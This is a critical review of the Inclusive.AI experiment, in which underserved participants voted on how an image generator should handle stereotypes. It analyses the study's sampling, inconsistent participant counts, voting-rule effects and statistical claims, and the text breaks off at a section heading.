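# What Inclusive.AI found when underserved groups voted on AI behavior

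## The 2023 experiment and the people who took part

Inclusive.AI is a web platform on which people discuss how an AI model should behave and then vote on changes to it. A team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign built it in 2023 with money from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The team tested it with two groups that AI companies seldom consult: people from the Global South (broadly, countries in Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, Asia and Oceania) and blind people in the United States. Both groups discussed stereotypes in AI-generated pictures. The team wanted to learn what they would want from an image generator, and whether the voting rules would change the result or how fair the vote felt.

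The interest in voting rules goes back to the grant. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow. It defined a democratic process as one in which "a broadly representative group of people" exchange opinions, deliberate, and reach a decision transparently. OpenAI expected each team to build a prototype, engage at least 500 participants, and publish its findings by October 20, 2023. The results would not bind the company, at least for the time being, and OpenAI wrote that finding better methods mattered more than the answers themselves. From OpenAI's list of policy questions, the Inclusive.AI team chose one about prompts such as "a CEO" or "a nurse", which don't specify what the person looks like: should a model produce varied pictures or uniform ones, and what should decide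 this?

Yang Wang and Yun Huang led the project at Illinois with Tanusree Sharma, then a doctoral student, who made it part of her dissertation. Dawn Song and Yujin Kwon joined from the University of California, Berkeley, and Sunny Liu and Jeff Hancock from Stanford. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, in *OpenAI-funded project aims to represent underserved groups in AI development*, reported a grant of $110,000 and over 800 proposals, while OpenAI's review, *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), gives $100,000 and nearly 1,000 applicants. The Illinois announcement also described a wider project, with a ChatGPT plugin and with teenagers, older adults and people of color among the participants. But the experiment ran on a separate website and recruited only the two groups.

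The team described the experiment in two papers. *Inclusive.AI* (Sharma, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) is a report to OpenAI, and *Democratic governance through DAO-based deliberation and voting for inclusive decision making* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version, published in Scientific Reports. Much of the text is the same in both, but some of the numbers differ.

### An hour on the platform

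The "DAO" in the second title stands for decentralized autonomous organization, a group without central management that decides by member votes. Members hold tokens, which are units of voting power. The votes are recorded on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers jointly maintain, and programs on it ("smart contracts") can carry out the result without anyone's further consent. Sharma, Kwon and colleagues (2023) report in *Unpacking How Decentralized Autonomous Organizations (DAOs) Work in Practice* that over 4,000 DAOs had been created by 2022. The first, an investment fund called The DAO, lost $50 million in cryptocurrency to hackers soon after raising its money. A more common weakness is that a wealthy member can buy control, because one token usually counts as one vote.

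Inclusive.AI adopted the tokens and the voting but not the automatic enforcement, so nothing connected the result to an actual image generator. Participants signed up by email, and a login service created a blockchain wallet for each of them in the background. Smart contracts put voting tokens into the wallet. Participants voted through Snapshot, a service that many DAOs use to hold votes off the blockchain. In their survey of the field, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) judge that Inclusive.AI and similar efforts used the blockchain as little more than a vehicle for voting. The design supports that judgment, since the researchers could have run the same experiment with an ordinary web poll.

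A session took about an hour. It began with a picture that DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, had made from the prompt "A nurse helping a CEO". The nurse was a woman and the CEO a man. A chatbot asked whether the participant would want the picture presented differently (yes, no or maybe), then asked questions meant to draw out what the person valued and why. Neither write-up explains in its main text how the blind participants learned what the picture showed.

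Participants then joined a discussion forum, where they read and answered one another's views. Those who did not know how to begin could choose a suggested topic, which the team had prepared from a pilot with 56 people in the United States and the Global South. Next, they voted on a proposal to update the model. Each participant divided a stock of tokens among four options, which were to leave the model unchanged or to change it in one of three ways. At the end of the session, participants completed a survey rating the process, including how democratic it was, on items that the team adapted from Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a political science project that measures democracy in countries.

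### Four ways to hold the vote

The experiment varied two features of the vote. The voting method was either weighted or quadratic, and voting power was either equal or split 20/80. Crossing the two gives four conditions, which is why researchers call this a 2x2 design. The platform assigned each participant to one condition at random, and nobody experienced more than one. The team ran the whole thing twice, first with people from the Global South (round 1) and then with blind people in the United States (round 2). The 2026 paper has these group sizes:

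| Condition | Round 1 | Round 2 | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic voting, equal power | 26 | 20 | 46 |
| Quadratic voting, 20/80 power | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| Weighted voting, equal power | 27 | 18 | 45 |
| Weighted voting, 20/80 power | 25 | 18 | 43 |
| Total | 102 | 75 | 177 |

These groups are small for detecting differences in opinion. Each condition also had its own forum, so people who voted under the same rules had read the same discussion. If one forum happened to contain a persuasive post against the use of personal data, for example, its members might have voted differently because of it, and the difference would look like an effect of the voting rules. Random assignment does not remove this problem, because it happens before the discussion starts.

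Weighted voting is the simple method. Each token counts as one vote, and a person can put all their tokens on one option or spread them around. Nobody needed to put the options in order, and the published results are shares of tokens. The team still often calls this "ranked" voting, and in the 2024 report Sharma and colleagues compare it to the preferential ballots of national elections.

In quadratic voting, the number of votes a person gives an option is the square root of the number of tokens they put on it. One token gives one vote, four tokens give two, and 16 give four, so each additional vote for the same option takes more tokens than the last.

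Weighted and quadratic voting differ most clearly when power is unequal. Suppose 25 people, about the size of one condition in round 1, share 100 tokens. Equal power gives everyone 4 tokens. Under 20/80 power, a fifth of the people hold 80% of the tokens, so five people have 16 each and the other twenty have 1 each. If each person puts all their tokens on one option, the five control 80 of the 100 votes in a weighted vote. In a quadratic vote, each of the five casts √16 = 4 votes and each of the twenty casts √1 = 1 vote, so both groups have 20 votes in total. The five's share falls from 80% to 50%, which is still far more than their fifth of the group, but the other twenty can now tie with them.

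Snapshot also squares each option's total before calculating percentages, according to its guide *Voting types*. Totals of 3 and 4 votes, for example, become 9 and 16, or 36% and 64%. This widens the margins but doesn't change the order of the options.

Quadratic voting also gives people more total votes when they spread their tokens across options. Someone with 16 tokens gets 4 votes by putting them all on one option, but 8 votes by putting 4 tokens on each of four options (2 votes each). Those 8 votes don't put any of the four options ahead of the others.

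The team chose quadratic voting because it is meant to protect minorities who feel strongly about an issue. It can do this in its usual form, where people have one budget for many separate questions and can save their votes for the question that matters most to them. Inclusive.AI participants voted once, on one question, so they could not save votes this way. On this ballot, quadratic voting gave strong preferences less weight than weighted voting did. Suppose two people have 4 tokens each, and one puts them all on option A while the other spreads them evenly over all four options. The first person gives A four times as many votes as the second in a weighted vote, but only twice as many in a quadratic vote. Quadratic voting could still reduce the influence of people with many tokens, but under equal power nobody had more than anyone else. If those participants had each put all their tokens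 on one option, the two methods would have produced the same shares of the vote.

Sharma and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that equal power can leave a minority at the mercy of the majority, and that extra power might make sense where an AI feature matters especially to one group, such as a tool for people with impaired vision. The idea is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it, because the extra tokens went to "early adopters", a label for a fifth of the participants in the condition, rather than to a group with a special stake in the question. Neither round had an obvious minority to favor, since everyone in round 1 had qualified as coming from the Global South and everyone in round 2 was blind. Wang had described the condition in the 2023 announcement as one where a small group gets most of the power "based on early adoption", which is closer to how power accumulates in a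 DAO than to a safeguard for the disadvantaged. Across both rounds, 86 people voted under 20/80 power, so only about 17 of them can have received the extra tokens.

### Who took part

The team recruited participants through its contacts, who passed the invitation on (snowball sampling), a post on its Facebook page, and direct messages. Participants had to be adults who used a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT or DALL·E and either came from the Global South or had a visual impairment. Each received a $40 Amazon gift card. When discussing ethics, the team also mentions participants' accounts on Prolific, a marketplace for paid study participants, but it does not list Prolific as a recruitment channel.

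Half of the participants were from the Global South and half were based in the United States. The countries that the team names are Bangladesh, India, Pakistan and Nigeria, without a count for each. About 40% of all participants were Asian or Asian American, 30% Black or African American, and 21% white. Men made up 60%. The sample was young, with 32% aged 18 to 24 and another 45% aged 25 to 34. It was also highly educated: 73% had at least a bachelor's degree. And 52% used AI tools almost every day, with a further 28% using them once or twice a week. (Roughly 5% had never used such a tool, or did not know what one was, which is hard to square with the entry requirement.)

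These participants may still represent the underserved in some ways. Technology underserves blind people whether or not they have degrees, and the blind group's heavy use of AI could count as expertise, since daily users are well placed to know where it fails. It also makes some sense to ask people who use image generators how those tools should behave.

The Global South group is harder to defend as representative. A degree holder in Dhaka or Lagos who uses ChatGPT most days and is two or three introductions away from an American research team belongs to a small, well-connected part of the population. Farmers, older people and anyone without a good internet connection had little chance of hearing about the study. In its review of the program, OpenAI reported that most of the ten teams had serious difficulty recruiting across the digital divide. It also reported that some teams found people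 recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that this optimism was associated with more support for how AI models behave. Recruiting through acquaintances may also add some goodwill toward the researchers. Both effects would raise ratings of an AI governance platform.

So the 2026 paper goes too far in claiming that the make-up of its groups mirrors the "current demographic proportions" of the two populations. It describes no quotas or weighting that could have achieved this, and snowball sampling alone does not. The participants belonged to underserved groups but were not a representative sample of them.

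### How many people?

The number of participants differs between documents. In the 2024 report, Sharma and colleagues count 183, with 102 in round 1 and 81 in round 2. In the 2026 paper, they count 177, with 102 in round 1 and 75 in round 2, and do not explain the difference. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences' project page, *Engaging Underserved Populations in Democratic Decision-Making on AI*, gives 235 users, as does *InclusiveAI*, the team's later appeal for funds on the crypto crowdfunding site Gitcoin. The pilot's 56 people may account for most of the gap, but adding them to the two totals gives 239 and 233, not 235. All these figures are less than half of the 500 participants that OpenAI had asked for.

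The demographic percentages fit a total of 184 people, rather than the published totals of 177 and 183. They are identical to two decimal places in the 2024 report and the 2026 paper, even though the totals differ by six people. The share aged 18 to 24 is 32.07%, which matches 59 people out of 184 but no whole number of people out of 177 or 183. The other age shares, the gender shares and the party affiliations also come out as whole numbers of people at 184. The most likely explanation is that the team calculated the percentages once, on an early version of the data, and never updated them. The resulting error is small. If the 177 are a subset of those 184, the share with a degree must still lie between about 72% and 76%.

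There is a more serious inconsistency about where the participants lived. The introduction to the 2026 paper by Sharma and colleagues describes "an online experiment of 177 US internet users", but a few pages later the paper places half the sample in the Global South. *Democratic approach to challenge, improve AI tools*, the press account from Sharma's current university, Penn State, refers to "177 participants from around the world". The phrase about US internet users may be left over from the team's later experiment on political video, since *Aligning AI with Public Values* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) uses almost the same words for a sample that was American.

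Yet the demographic figures do not fit a clean split between two populations either. Round 1's 102 people would be 55% of 184, not half. And 59% of participants identified with the Democratic, Republican or Libertarian party, which is more than the half supposedly based in the United States. Some people abroad may have picked the American party they liked best. Or part of the Global South group may have come from those countries but lived in the United States, as students for example. That is a guess, but it would be unsurprising given that participants were recruited through an American university's contacts, and it would mean the experiment reached an even narrower part of the Global South.

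## What participants wanted from image generators

Tanusree Sharma later told Penn State that an AI asked for a CEO or a nurse may produce "gender-biased images that reflect embedded stereotypes". Most of the participants the team quotes were less troubled by the picture of a female nurse helping a male CEO. Sharma and colleagues report in the 2026 paper that neither group rejected stereotypes outright, and that both saw cases where a stereotype matches the facts. Someone from the Global South wrote, "I see almost 100% of nurses are women", and added that anyone who wants a different picture can ask for one. A participant in the United States put the figure at 86% and thought the AI should challenge the stereotype only when a user asks it to. A few people disagreed on ethical grounds and considered representation more important than statistical accuracy.

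Participants also wanted more control over the result. Some asked for several pictures per prompt, and one suggested that these should "randomize the sex, race, etc of the people displayed". This would partly ease the problem of stereotypes, since a prompt for a nurse could produce four different nurses instead of one, although somebody must still choose the mix. Others wanted to change particular parts of a picture and see it update as they worked. Some wanted a description of the picture and the reasons behind it, so that they would know which parts to change.

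Participants' worries were more varied. Some feared that AI pictures would be unoriginal or present a false perfection. Some worried about their privacy if the AI used personal data to tailor its pictures, and others thought that too much tailoring would show people less of other cultures and races. Blind participants stressed that AI should represent everyone, including disabled people and people of different ethnic backgrounds. Other concerns were that people could exploit society's existing biases to manipulate others with AI pictures, and that many users understand too little about AI to use it well.

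### How the team found these themes

The team first sorted the messages participants had sent to the chatbot into four clusters by meaning. An OpenAI model (Ada-2) turned each message into a list of numbers, with similar lists for messages of similar meaning, and the k-means algorithm grouped them. In one cluster, participants contrasted the roles in the picture, such as nurse and CEO. The second cluster contains reflections on bias and harm, the third contains instructions for changing the picture, and the fourth contains mostly short replies.

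These clusters group messages by kind, not by opinion, so two people who disagreed about whether the nurse should be a woman could easily end up in the same cluster. The themes came from the next step, in which the researchers read the chats and forum posts and labeled the recurring ideas by hand. They present the result as a preview of some themes and don't count how many people expressed each one in either paper, so a view they attribute to "participants" could come from many people or only a few.

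The quotations also need some caution, because their wording differs between the two papers. In the 2024 report, Sharma and colleagues print the nurse quotation from the Global South without the sentence about almost 100% of nurses, which is the only part that appeals to facts. Another participant's remarks on the picture include "I want to maintain the presentation of the image" in 2024 but not in 2026. The team may have cut the same transcripts differently each time, but it marks no cuts. I would rely on the quotations for the gist of what people said, but not for their exact words.

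### Differences between the groups

The team interpreted participants from the Global South as accepting a compromise. One asked for "some sort of middle ground", with enough variety to show that a role can look different ways and enough familiar pictures to avoid confusing the user. Participants in this group also tolerated pictures that didn't entirely match what they had in mind. Participants in the United States wanted the AI to be accurate or to say when it wasn't. One wanted no middle ground, writing that "50% is not a thing for AI unless said so".

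These two quotations share a phrase, but the first is about how much variety the pictures should have, and the second seems to be about whether the AI gets things right. One person could hold both views.

Global South participants also cared whether the scene was socially appropriate. One found it odd that the nurse and the CEO stood so close together, and thought the picture would look more typical if the nurse didn't touch him. Sharma and colleagues write that such norms were absent among the US participants, but their list of themes in the 2024 report includes "appropriateness" for both groups. The list includes the request for several pictures only for the United States and the request for an explanation only for the Global South.

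In the discussion section of the 2026 paper, the team contrasts Global South participants, who considered a female nurse statistically accurate, with US participants, who "showed lower tolerance for such representations". This contradicts the paper's results, where the person who defended the picture with the 86% figure was in the United States.

Even if the differences are real, they may have nothing to do with geography. Round 1 covered the Global South and round 2 covered blind people in the United States, so country, disability and round all changed together. Blindness could explain the demand for accuracy well, because people who cannot see a picture cannot check it themselves and have to rely on the description they get. In an example from the 2024 report, blind users protested when Be My AI, a feature that describes photos, stopped describing the people in them.

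The remark about the nurse standing too close has a similar problem. Blind participants could object to the pose only if they knew about it, and the team does not explain in the main text of either paper how it made the picture accessible to them. If the description they were given left out the pose, their silence is not evidence about American norms. Timing may also matter, since OpenAI noted in its review that many of the ten teams found that opinions changed often, even from day to day. Including sighted Americans or blind people from the Global South would have helped separate these explanations.

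### Talking to a chatbot and to other people

The team noticed that people expressed scattered, isolated views to the chatbot but gave more considered answers and disagreed more on the forum. It cites a forum participant who wanted to keep stereotypes out of pictures, tried to think of a standard, and concluded, "I honestly have no definitive answer". Sharma and colleagues connect this difference to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users.

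That may be part of it, but there are more ordinary explanations. A forum contains many people's opinions and a chat contains only one person's, so forum participants have more to disagree about. Participants also reached the forum after the chatbot had made them think about the question. The team cites a two-dimensional plot in which the four message clusters lie apart as evidence for the contrast, but the plot contains only messages to the chatbot, so it can't support a comparison with the forum.

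The chatbot may also have put some people off. In *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, Moats and Ganguly (2024) reviewed the ten projects and asked how far AI moderation can work for people skeptical of AI, who they suggest may need human moderators. They describe the chatbot as moderating Inclusive.AI's group discussions. It actually talked with participants one at a time, but the objection applies to those chats too. The experiment could not show much about how skeptics would react to the chatbot, because the entry rules asked for people who already used generative AI.

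The forum had only static instructions and some ready-made topics. The team lists this as a limitation in the 2026 paper and proposes an AI facilitator that would help people understand each other without taking sides. A facilitator might improve the discussion, but it would worsen the problem that Moats and Ganguly raise.

### The four options on the ballot

After the discussion, participants divided their tokens among four options:

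- leave the current model unchanged
- let the model draw on additional information about the user
- have it track what the user prefers and act on that
- attach specific flags or tags to each request

The main text of both papers gives little more detail. Presumably the second option means that the AI would consider facts about the user, the third that it would learn from the user's earlier choices, and the fourth that users would specify in each request what they want to see.

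Sharma and colleagues write that the options came from participants' chats and group discussions. The voters' own discussions are very unlikely to have produced them, since a session lasted about an hour and all the groups had the same four options. The options more likely came from earlier sessions or the pilot.

Participants could not add their own options. In the 2024 report, Sharma and colleagues state that "Everyone had access to propose and vote", but their limitations section explains that only "AI actors" could create proposals in this round. The term seems to mean AI companies, whose role the researchers played. The team hopes to let users write proposals later.

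Because of this restriction, the ballot left out some of the wishes from the discussions. Participants could not vote for several pictures per prompt, an explanation of the picture, or changes to the training data, although the 2024 report lists training data as a theme for both groups. Moats and Ganguly criticize the whole OpenAI program for assuming that the public should adjust one general-purpose model, when people may have more fundamental concerns about the data or the company's business model. They point to another of the ten projects, Ubuntu-AI, which worked with African artists on a separate image generator that would trace pictures back to the artists and credit or pay them. The Inclusive.AI ballot offered no option like that. Two of its three proposed changes also involved learning more about the user, which some participants had worried about.

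### How participants divided their tokens

The table gives the average percentage of tokens that participants in the 2026 paper put on each option. The rows for whole rounds and the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Group | Current model | Additional user information | Track preferences | Flags or tags | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Round 1 (Global South)** | | | | | |
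| Quadratic, equal power | 16.3 | 16.0 | 32.2 | 25.8 | 9.8 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 power | 9.0 | 14.9 | 33.6 | 26.5 | 16.0 |
| Weighted, equal power | 14.8 | 25.5 | 32.0 | 21.0 | 6.7 |
| Weighted, 20/80 power | 11.3 | 28.0 | 30.1 | 23.4 | 7.2 |
| Whole round | 13.0 | 21.2 | 31.9 | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| **Round 2 (blind people in the US)** | | | | | |
| Quadratic, equal power | 12.1 | 21.0 | 28.2 | 33.2 | 5.5 |
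| Quadratic, 20/80 power | 10.8 | 21.0 | 32.1 | 34.4 | 1.7 |
| Weighted, equal power | 5.3 | 17.7 | 36.3 | 40.7 | 0.0 |
| Weighted, 20/80 power | 10.7 | 27.8 | 38.1 | 22.3 | 1.1 |
| Whole round | 9.8 | 21.8 | 33.5 | 32.7 | 2.2 |

Few participants wanted to keep the current model. It came last in seven of the eight groups, and in the eighth it scored only 0.3 points above the lowest option. This is slightly at odds with the discussions, where several people defended the picture of a female nurse. But someone can think a female nurse is a sensible default and still want an easier way to ask for something else.

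The option of tracking preferences led in all four groups in round 1. In round 2, it was practically level with flags or tags overall, and slightly ahead, but flags led in three of the four groups. Those leads were only two to five points, in groups of 18 to 20 people whose individual shares typically varied by about 20 points, so chance could easily have produced them. They are weak evidence that blind participants preferred to give explicit instructions. Blind participants did give flags a larger share than Global South participants did, but they liked tracking just as much.

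Although some participants worried about privacy, the two options that draw on the user's information or preferences together received about half of the tokens in each round. Few participants may have had this worry, or those who did may have voted for flags. We can't tell without knowing how many participants raised each theme.

Each person's four percentages should add up to 100, and so should the averages, but nearly a tenth of the total is missing from the last column in round 1. Perhaps some participants did not vote or left tokens unused. The team does not explain the gap.

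### Did the voting rules change the result?

These averages count everyone equally, however many tokens they held, so they are not the official result. Suppose again that five of 25 people hold 16 tokens each and the other twenty hold one each. If the five put all their tokens on flags and the twenty put theirs on tracking, the average share for flags is 20%, but flags wins a weighted vote with 80 of the 100 votes.

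Sharma and colleagues chart the official results in the 2024 report, but they don't name the winners in the text of that report or the 2026 paper. Under weighted voting with equal power, the average shares should agree with the tally, so tracking would have won in round 1 and flags in round 2. For the other arrangements, the averages aren't enough to determine the winner.

The team used multivariate analysis of variance (MANOVA) to test whether voting method and voting power affected how people divided their tokens. MANOVA checks whether groups differ in several averages at once, here the four token shares. The voting method made a difference in round 1 (p = 0.022), meaning that a difference at least this large would appear about 2% of the time if the method had no effect. It had no clear effect in round 2 (p = 0.37). Voting power had no clear effect in either round (p = 0.63 and p = 0.40).

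The round 1 difference came mainly from one option, additional user information, which received about 27% of the tokens under weighted voting and 15% under quadratic voting, a drop of 11 points. Tracking and flags together gained only about half of those points. The rest corresponds to the larger share of tokens unaccounted for under quadratic voting, so some of the effect may come from people who did not use all their tokens.

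Both quadratic groups gave this option a lower share than both weighted groups did, which a persuasive post in one group's forum would not by itself explain. But the pattern did not clearly return in round 2, and with four tests there is about a 9% chance of getting at least one p-value this low by luck. It is also hard to see why quadratic voting would have this effect. It rewards people for spreading their tokens, which should push each option's share closer to 25%, but this option's share moved further away.

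The team also ran an analysis that let the effect of voting power vary with the voting method. For power in round 2, this gave p = 0.08, which Sharma and colleagues call significant. That meets a cutoff of 0.10 but not the usual 0.05. Because of how the team coded the conditions, this p-value applies only to the two weighted groups, where flags fell from 41% under equal power to 22% under 20/80 power. The gap is large, but it comes from 36 people in two separate forums, and the test of whether power mattered more under one voting method than the other gave p = 0.22.

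The evidence is weak for the 2024 report's claim that the voting arrangements "led to different winning outcomes". The winners may well have differed, but four groups of about 20 people, each with its own discussion, could choose different winners even under identical rules. To isolate the effect of the rules, the team could have counted one set of ballots in several ways, although this would miss any change in how people vote when they know the rules.

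The 2026 paper makes the stronger claim that quadratic voting gave marginalized participants significantly more influence over design decisions than one person, one vote would have. The experiment could not measure this because neither round included a majority group whose influence quadratic voting could have shifted to them.

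## Which voting arrangement participants judged fair

The team used the survey at the end of each session to check whether the voting rules affected how fair the vote felt, even if they hardly changed the result.

Part of the survey asked participants how much they agreed with statements about the session as a whole, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The average rating was 6.23 for finding the experience enjoyable or meaningful, 6.14 for believing their contributions would be used appropriately, and 5.80 for trusting the process to settle the question of stereotypes in line with public consensus.

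In the 2026 paper, Sharma and colleagues attribute these scores to all 177 participants, but the reported percentages fit a total of only 138 answers. For example, 46.4% strongly agreed that the experience was enjoyable, which matches 64 people out of 138 but no whole number out of 177. The team doesn't give the count of 138, which is inferred from the percentages, but it also reproduces the averages of 6.23 and 6.14. The missing 39 people may have enjoyed the session less, but even if all of them had answered "neutral", the average for enjoyment would still be 5.7.

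The percentages for trust in the process add up to 104.5%, possibly because of two typos. If 7.2% should be 2.2% and 0.2% should be 0.7%, the total is 100% and the average is 5.80.

Most people who answered liked the session. The 2026 paper also concludes that a DAO-based process can increase satisfaction compared to centralized approaches. But the experiment had no group for whom a company decided, and none that filled in an ordinary questionnaire instead, so it has no scores to compare these with.

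About 81% agreed or strongly agreed that their contributions would be used appropriately, although OpenAI had not committed to acting on the results. But one participant wrote, "I am skeptical that developers will do the right thing", citing commercial needs, lack of time and a failure to value disabled people's input. (In the 2024 version, the same remark begins with "I hope so" and doesn't mention commercial needs.) In its January 2024 review, OpenAI announced a "Collective Alignment" team that would build a system for collecting public input and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes, but it did not say that it would act on this vote.

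### Rating an hour with a tool for countries

The questions about democracy came from V-Dem, which measures something much larger. As Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Methodology*, explain, more than 5,000 experts have contributed ratings of countries, and a statistical model combines the ratings that several experts give the same country. V-Dem then scores each country on five principles:

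- electoral: elections make rulers responsive to citizens
- liberal: individuals and minorities have protection from the state and from the majority
- participatory: citizens take an active part, and not only by voting
- deliberative: respectful, reasoned discussion informs decisions
- egalitarian: all groups are equally able to use their political rights

The Inclusive.AI team turned these principles into short sets of statements, which participants rated from 1 to 5. It added five more sets on political equality, civil liberties, the rule of law, judicial constraints on the executive, and the role of civil society.

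Coppedge and colleagues note that V-Dem does not measure democracy in very small communities, such as school boards and corporations, and that other subjects may need different methods. It is still reasonable for Inclusive.AI to borrow V-Dem's concepts, since people can have views on whether a small vote was free or equal. But its raters were participants who had known the process for an hour, whereas V-Dem relies on experts who have studied the institutions they rate.

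The survey for the team's second experiment shows how the adaptation worked. *From Experts to the Public* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024), the paper on political video also titled *Aligning AI with Public Values*, includes it in full. Some statements concern things that were the same under every voting arrangement, such as whether all users had the right to vote. Others required participants to predict things they had no way of knowing, such as whether developers will put users' interests first. One statement on political equality, "Wealthy individuals do not have more political influence than ordinary citizens", doesn't mention the platform at all. If the image experiment used similar statements, some of its scores are weak evidence about the voting rules.

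Overall, participants rated the process highly on these measures. The ratings show that participants felt the process was democratic, but Sharma and colleagues go further and write that the result "shows our voting process is democratic". A panel of experts might have rated it lower because the researchers wrote all the options and nobody had to carry out the result.

### What the voting rules did to the ratings

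The team used linear regression to estimate how each feature of the vote affected each rating. A coefficient of +0.393 means that the average rating was 0.393 points higher on the 5-point scale. These are the effects that the team reports in the text of the 2026 paper:

| Rating | Coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| **Quadratic instead of weighted voting** | | |
| The voting method was fair | +0.393 | 0.037 |
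| Political equality | +0.258 | 0.058 |
| Civil liberties | −0.198 | 0.022 |
| Participatory democracy | −0.223 | 0.044 |
| Liberal democracy | −0.214 | 0.059 |
| Judicial constraints on the executive | −0.205 | 0.081 |
| Good at maintaining order (direction unclear) | −0.330 | 0.031 |
| **Equal instead of 20/80 power** | | |
| The power distribution can cause unexpected outcomes | −0.972 | below 0.001 |
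| Electoral democracy | +0.279 | 0.001 |
| Decisive (direction unclear) | −0.426 | below 0.001 |
| Good at maintaining order (direction unclear) | −0.306 | 0.046 |
| **Additional effect of combining the two** | | |
| The voting method was meaningful for including my voice | +0.625 | 0.003 |
| Deliberative democracy | +0.603 | 0.033 |

The coefficients are the same in the 2024 report, even though it includes six more participants. The only difference is the p-value for political equality, which was 0.068 in 2024.

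The clearest finding is that participants preferred equal power. Under the 20/80 split, they agreed more strongly that the distribution of power could lead to unexpected outcomes, by almost a full point compared with equal power. The team did not tell participants which condition they were in, so this difference suggests that they noticed the inequality. Equal power also raised ratings of electoral democracy.

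Neither paper reports an effect on the most direct survey question, which was whether the distribution of voting power among users was equitable. This is odd, because equal power should have done well on it. The papers also don't separate the roughly 17 people who received extra tokens in the 20/80 condition from the others in that condition, who had more reason to complain.

The results for quadratic voting are mixed. Participants rated it fairer than weighted voting, and one who had never come across it called it "one of the fairest voting and decision-making experiences". In the 2026 version, but not the 2024 one, this person also says that the vote treated everyone equally, which would be just as true of weighted voting with equal power.

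But quadratic voting also scored lower on civil liberties and participatory democracy, with weaker evidence that it scored lower on liberal democracy and judicial constraints. Judging by p-values, the evidence that it reduced participants' sense of civil liberties is stronger than the evidence that it seemed fairer. The team chose quadratic voting to protect minorities, yet three of the four low scores concern that protection, because V-Dem treats protection from the majority as part of the liberal principle, and civil liberties and judicial constraints as ways of securing it.

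Some people may have found the square roots confusing and felt less in control. It is harder to explain why a way of counting votes would make anyone feel less free to speak, which is the subject of the civil liberties statements in the later survey. The low scores could plausibly be due to chance, but so could the favorable result on fairness. Sharma and colleagues report the low scores without trying to explain them. In their discussion, they write only that the high V-Dem ratings confirm "the democratic integrity of our voting mechanisms".

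The last two rows of the table are interaction effects, which measure how far the effect of combining quadratic voting with equal power differs from the sum of their separate effects. A positive coefficient there doesn't by itself show that the combination scored highest. Suppose weighted voting with 20/80 power scores 4.2, and quadratic voting alone or equal power alone would lower this to 3.9. Adding the two effects gives 3.6 for the combination, and an interaction of +0.6 brings it back to 4.2, the same as the starting score. The team does describe agreement about having a voice as especially high under quadratic voting and equal power, so the combination may well have come first on that question.

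The separate forums could also explain the result for deliberative democracy, since a livelier discussion in one forum would make the process seem more deliberative regardless of the voting rule.

### People who trusted AI gave higher ratings

The ratings also varied with what participants thought of AI. Those who expected AI to treat them fairly were more likely to find the voting method relevant to the proposal (a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). They also tended to give higher scores for the rule of law (0.31) and egalitarian democracy (0.29). In the 2024 report, Sharma and colleagues find similar correlations for people who trusted OpenAI to act if something went wrong. The 2026 paper reports the same numbers but replaces "OpenAI" with "AI actors".

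These correlations are modest, since 0.33 corresponds to about 11% of the variation in the ratings. Some people's tendency to agree with any statement could partly explain them. It can't fully explain them, because people who said they did *not* fully trust AI's abilities gave electoral democracy lower scores (−0.28).

The correlations make it more plausible that this sample of AI users rated the platform higher than the general public would. Any such bias should not distort the comparison between voting arrangements much, because the platform randomly assigned people to them.

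The 2024 report presents the correlations under the question of whether the voting outcome reflected the majority's values. The correlations can't be used to tell whether it did, because they relate people's attitudes to their ratings of the process and don't involve the outcome.

### Did the vote seem more orderly or less?

Three coefficients in the table are negative, which would normally mean lower ratings, but Sharma and colleagues interpret them as higher ratings. They write that participants found the process more decisive under equal power, and better at maintaining order under both equal power and quadratic voting.

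The likely explanation is that the survey worded the statements negatively, so that agreement was a criticism. The survey in *From Experts to the Public* includes the statement "The decision-making process was indecisive". The team seems to have modeled its three general questions on the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll that includes the statement "Democracies aren't good at maintaining order" (IHSN, *World Values Survey 1999-2004, Wave 4*, 2021). The poll data site Voxdash lists two more statements from the poll, *Democracies are indecisive and have too much squabbling* and *Democracy may have problems but it's better than any other form*. The last is almost identical to the team's third question.

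The correlations in the 2024 report support this explanation for decisiveness. People who trusted AI to be fair rated nearly everything higher but this item lower (−0.18), and people who distrusted AI's abilities rated it higher (+0.24). That makes sense if the item was actually worded as "indecisive". The team would then have reversed the answers for the averages but not for the regressions.

The item about order is less clear. It has a weak negative correlation with trust in AI's fairness (−0.11) and almost none with distrust of AI's abilities (−0.015). The later survey also words it positively, as "good at maintaining order". If the image survey did too, then quadratic voting and equal power both made the process seem less orderly, and the published finding is backwards. A caption in the 2024 report words both items positively, but it may be a paraphrase, and neither paper mentions reverse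 coding in its main text. This uncertainty matters because the 2026 paper's discussion highlights order as a particular strength of quadratic voting with equal power.

### How many of the effects could be luck?

The survey measured 23 outcomes: three general questions about the decision process, ten about the voting method and voting power, and ten V-Dem measures. If a feature of the vote had no effect on any of them, about one in 20 tests would still fall below p = 0.05, or roughly one false positive each for voting method, voting power and their interaction. Sharma and colleagues also report results with p-values between 0.05 and 0.10 as findings, which doubles the expected number of false positives.

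Neither paper mentions a correction for multiple tests in its main text. The Bonferroni correction, a strict one, divides the significance cutoff by the number of tests, which gives about 0.002 for 23 outcomes. Only three effects would remain significant, those of equal power on unexpected outcomes, decisiveness and electoral democracy. The interaction for having a voice (p = 0.003) is just above the cutoff. No effect of quadratic voting alone, favorable or unfavorable, is close to it.

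The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when outcomes are related, as these are. But false positives also tend to occur together when outcomes are related. If a few dissatisfied people happened to be in the quadratic groups, they could have lowered several of the V-Dem scores at once. The four low scores for quadratic voting may therefore be closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

### Was quadratic voting with equal power the most democratic?

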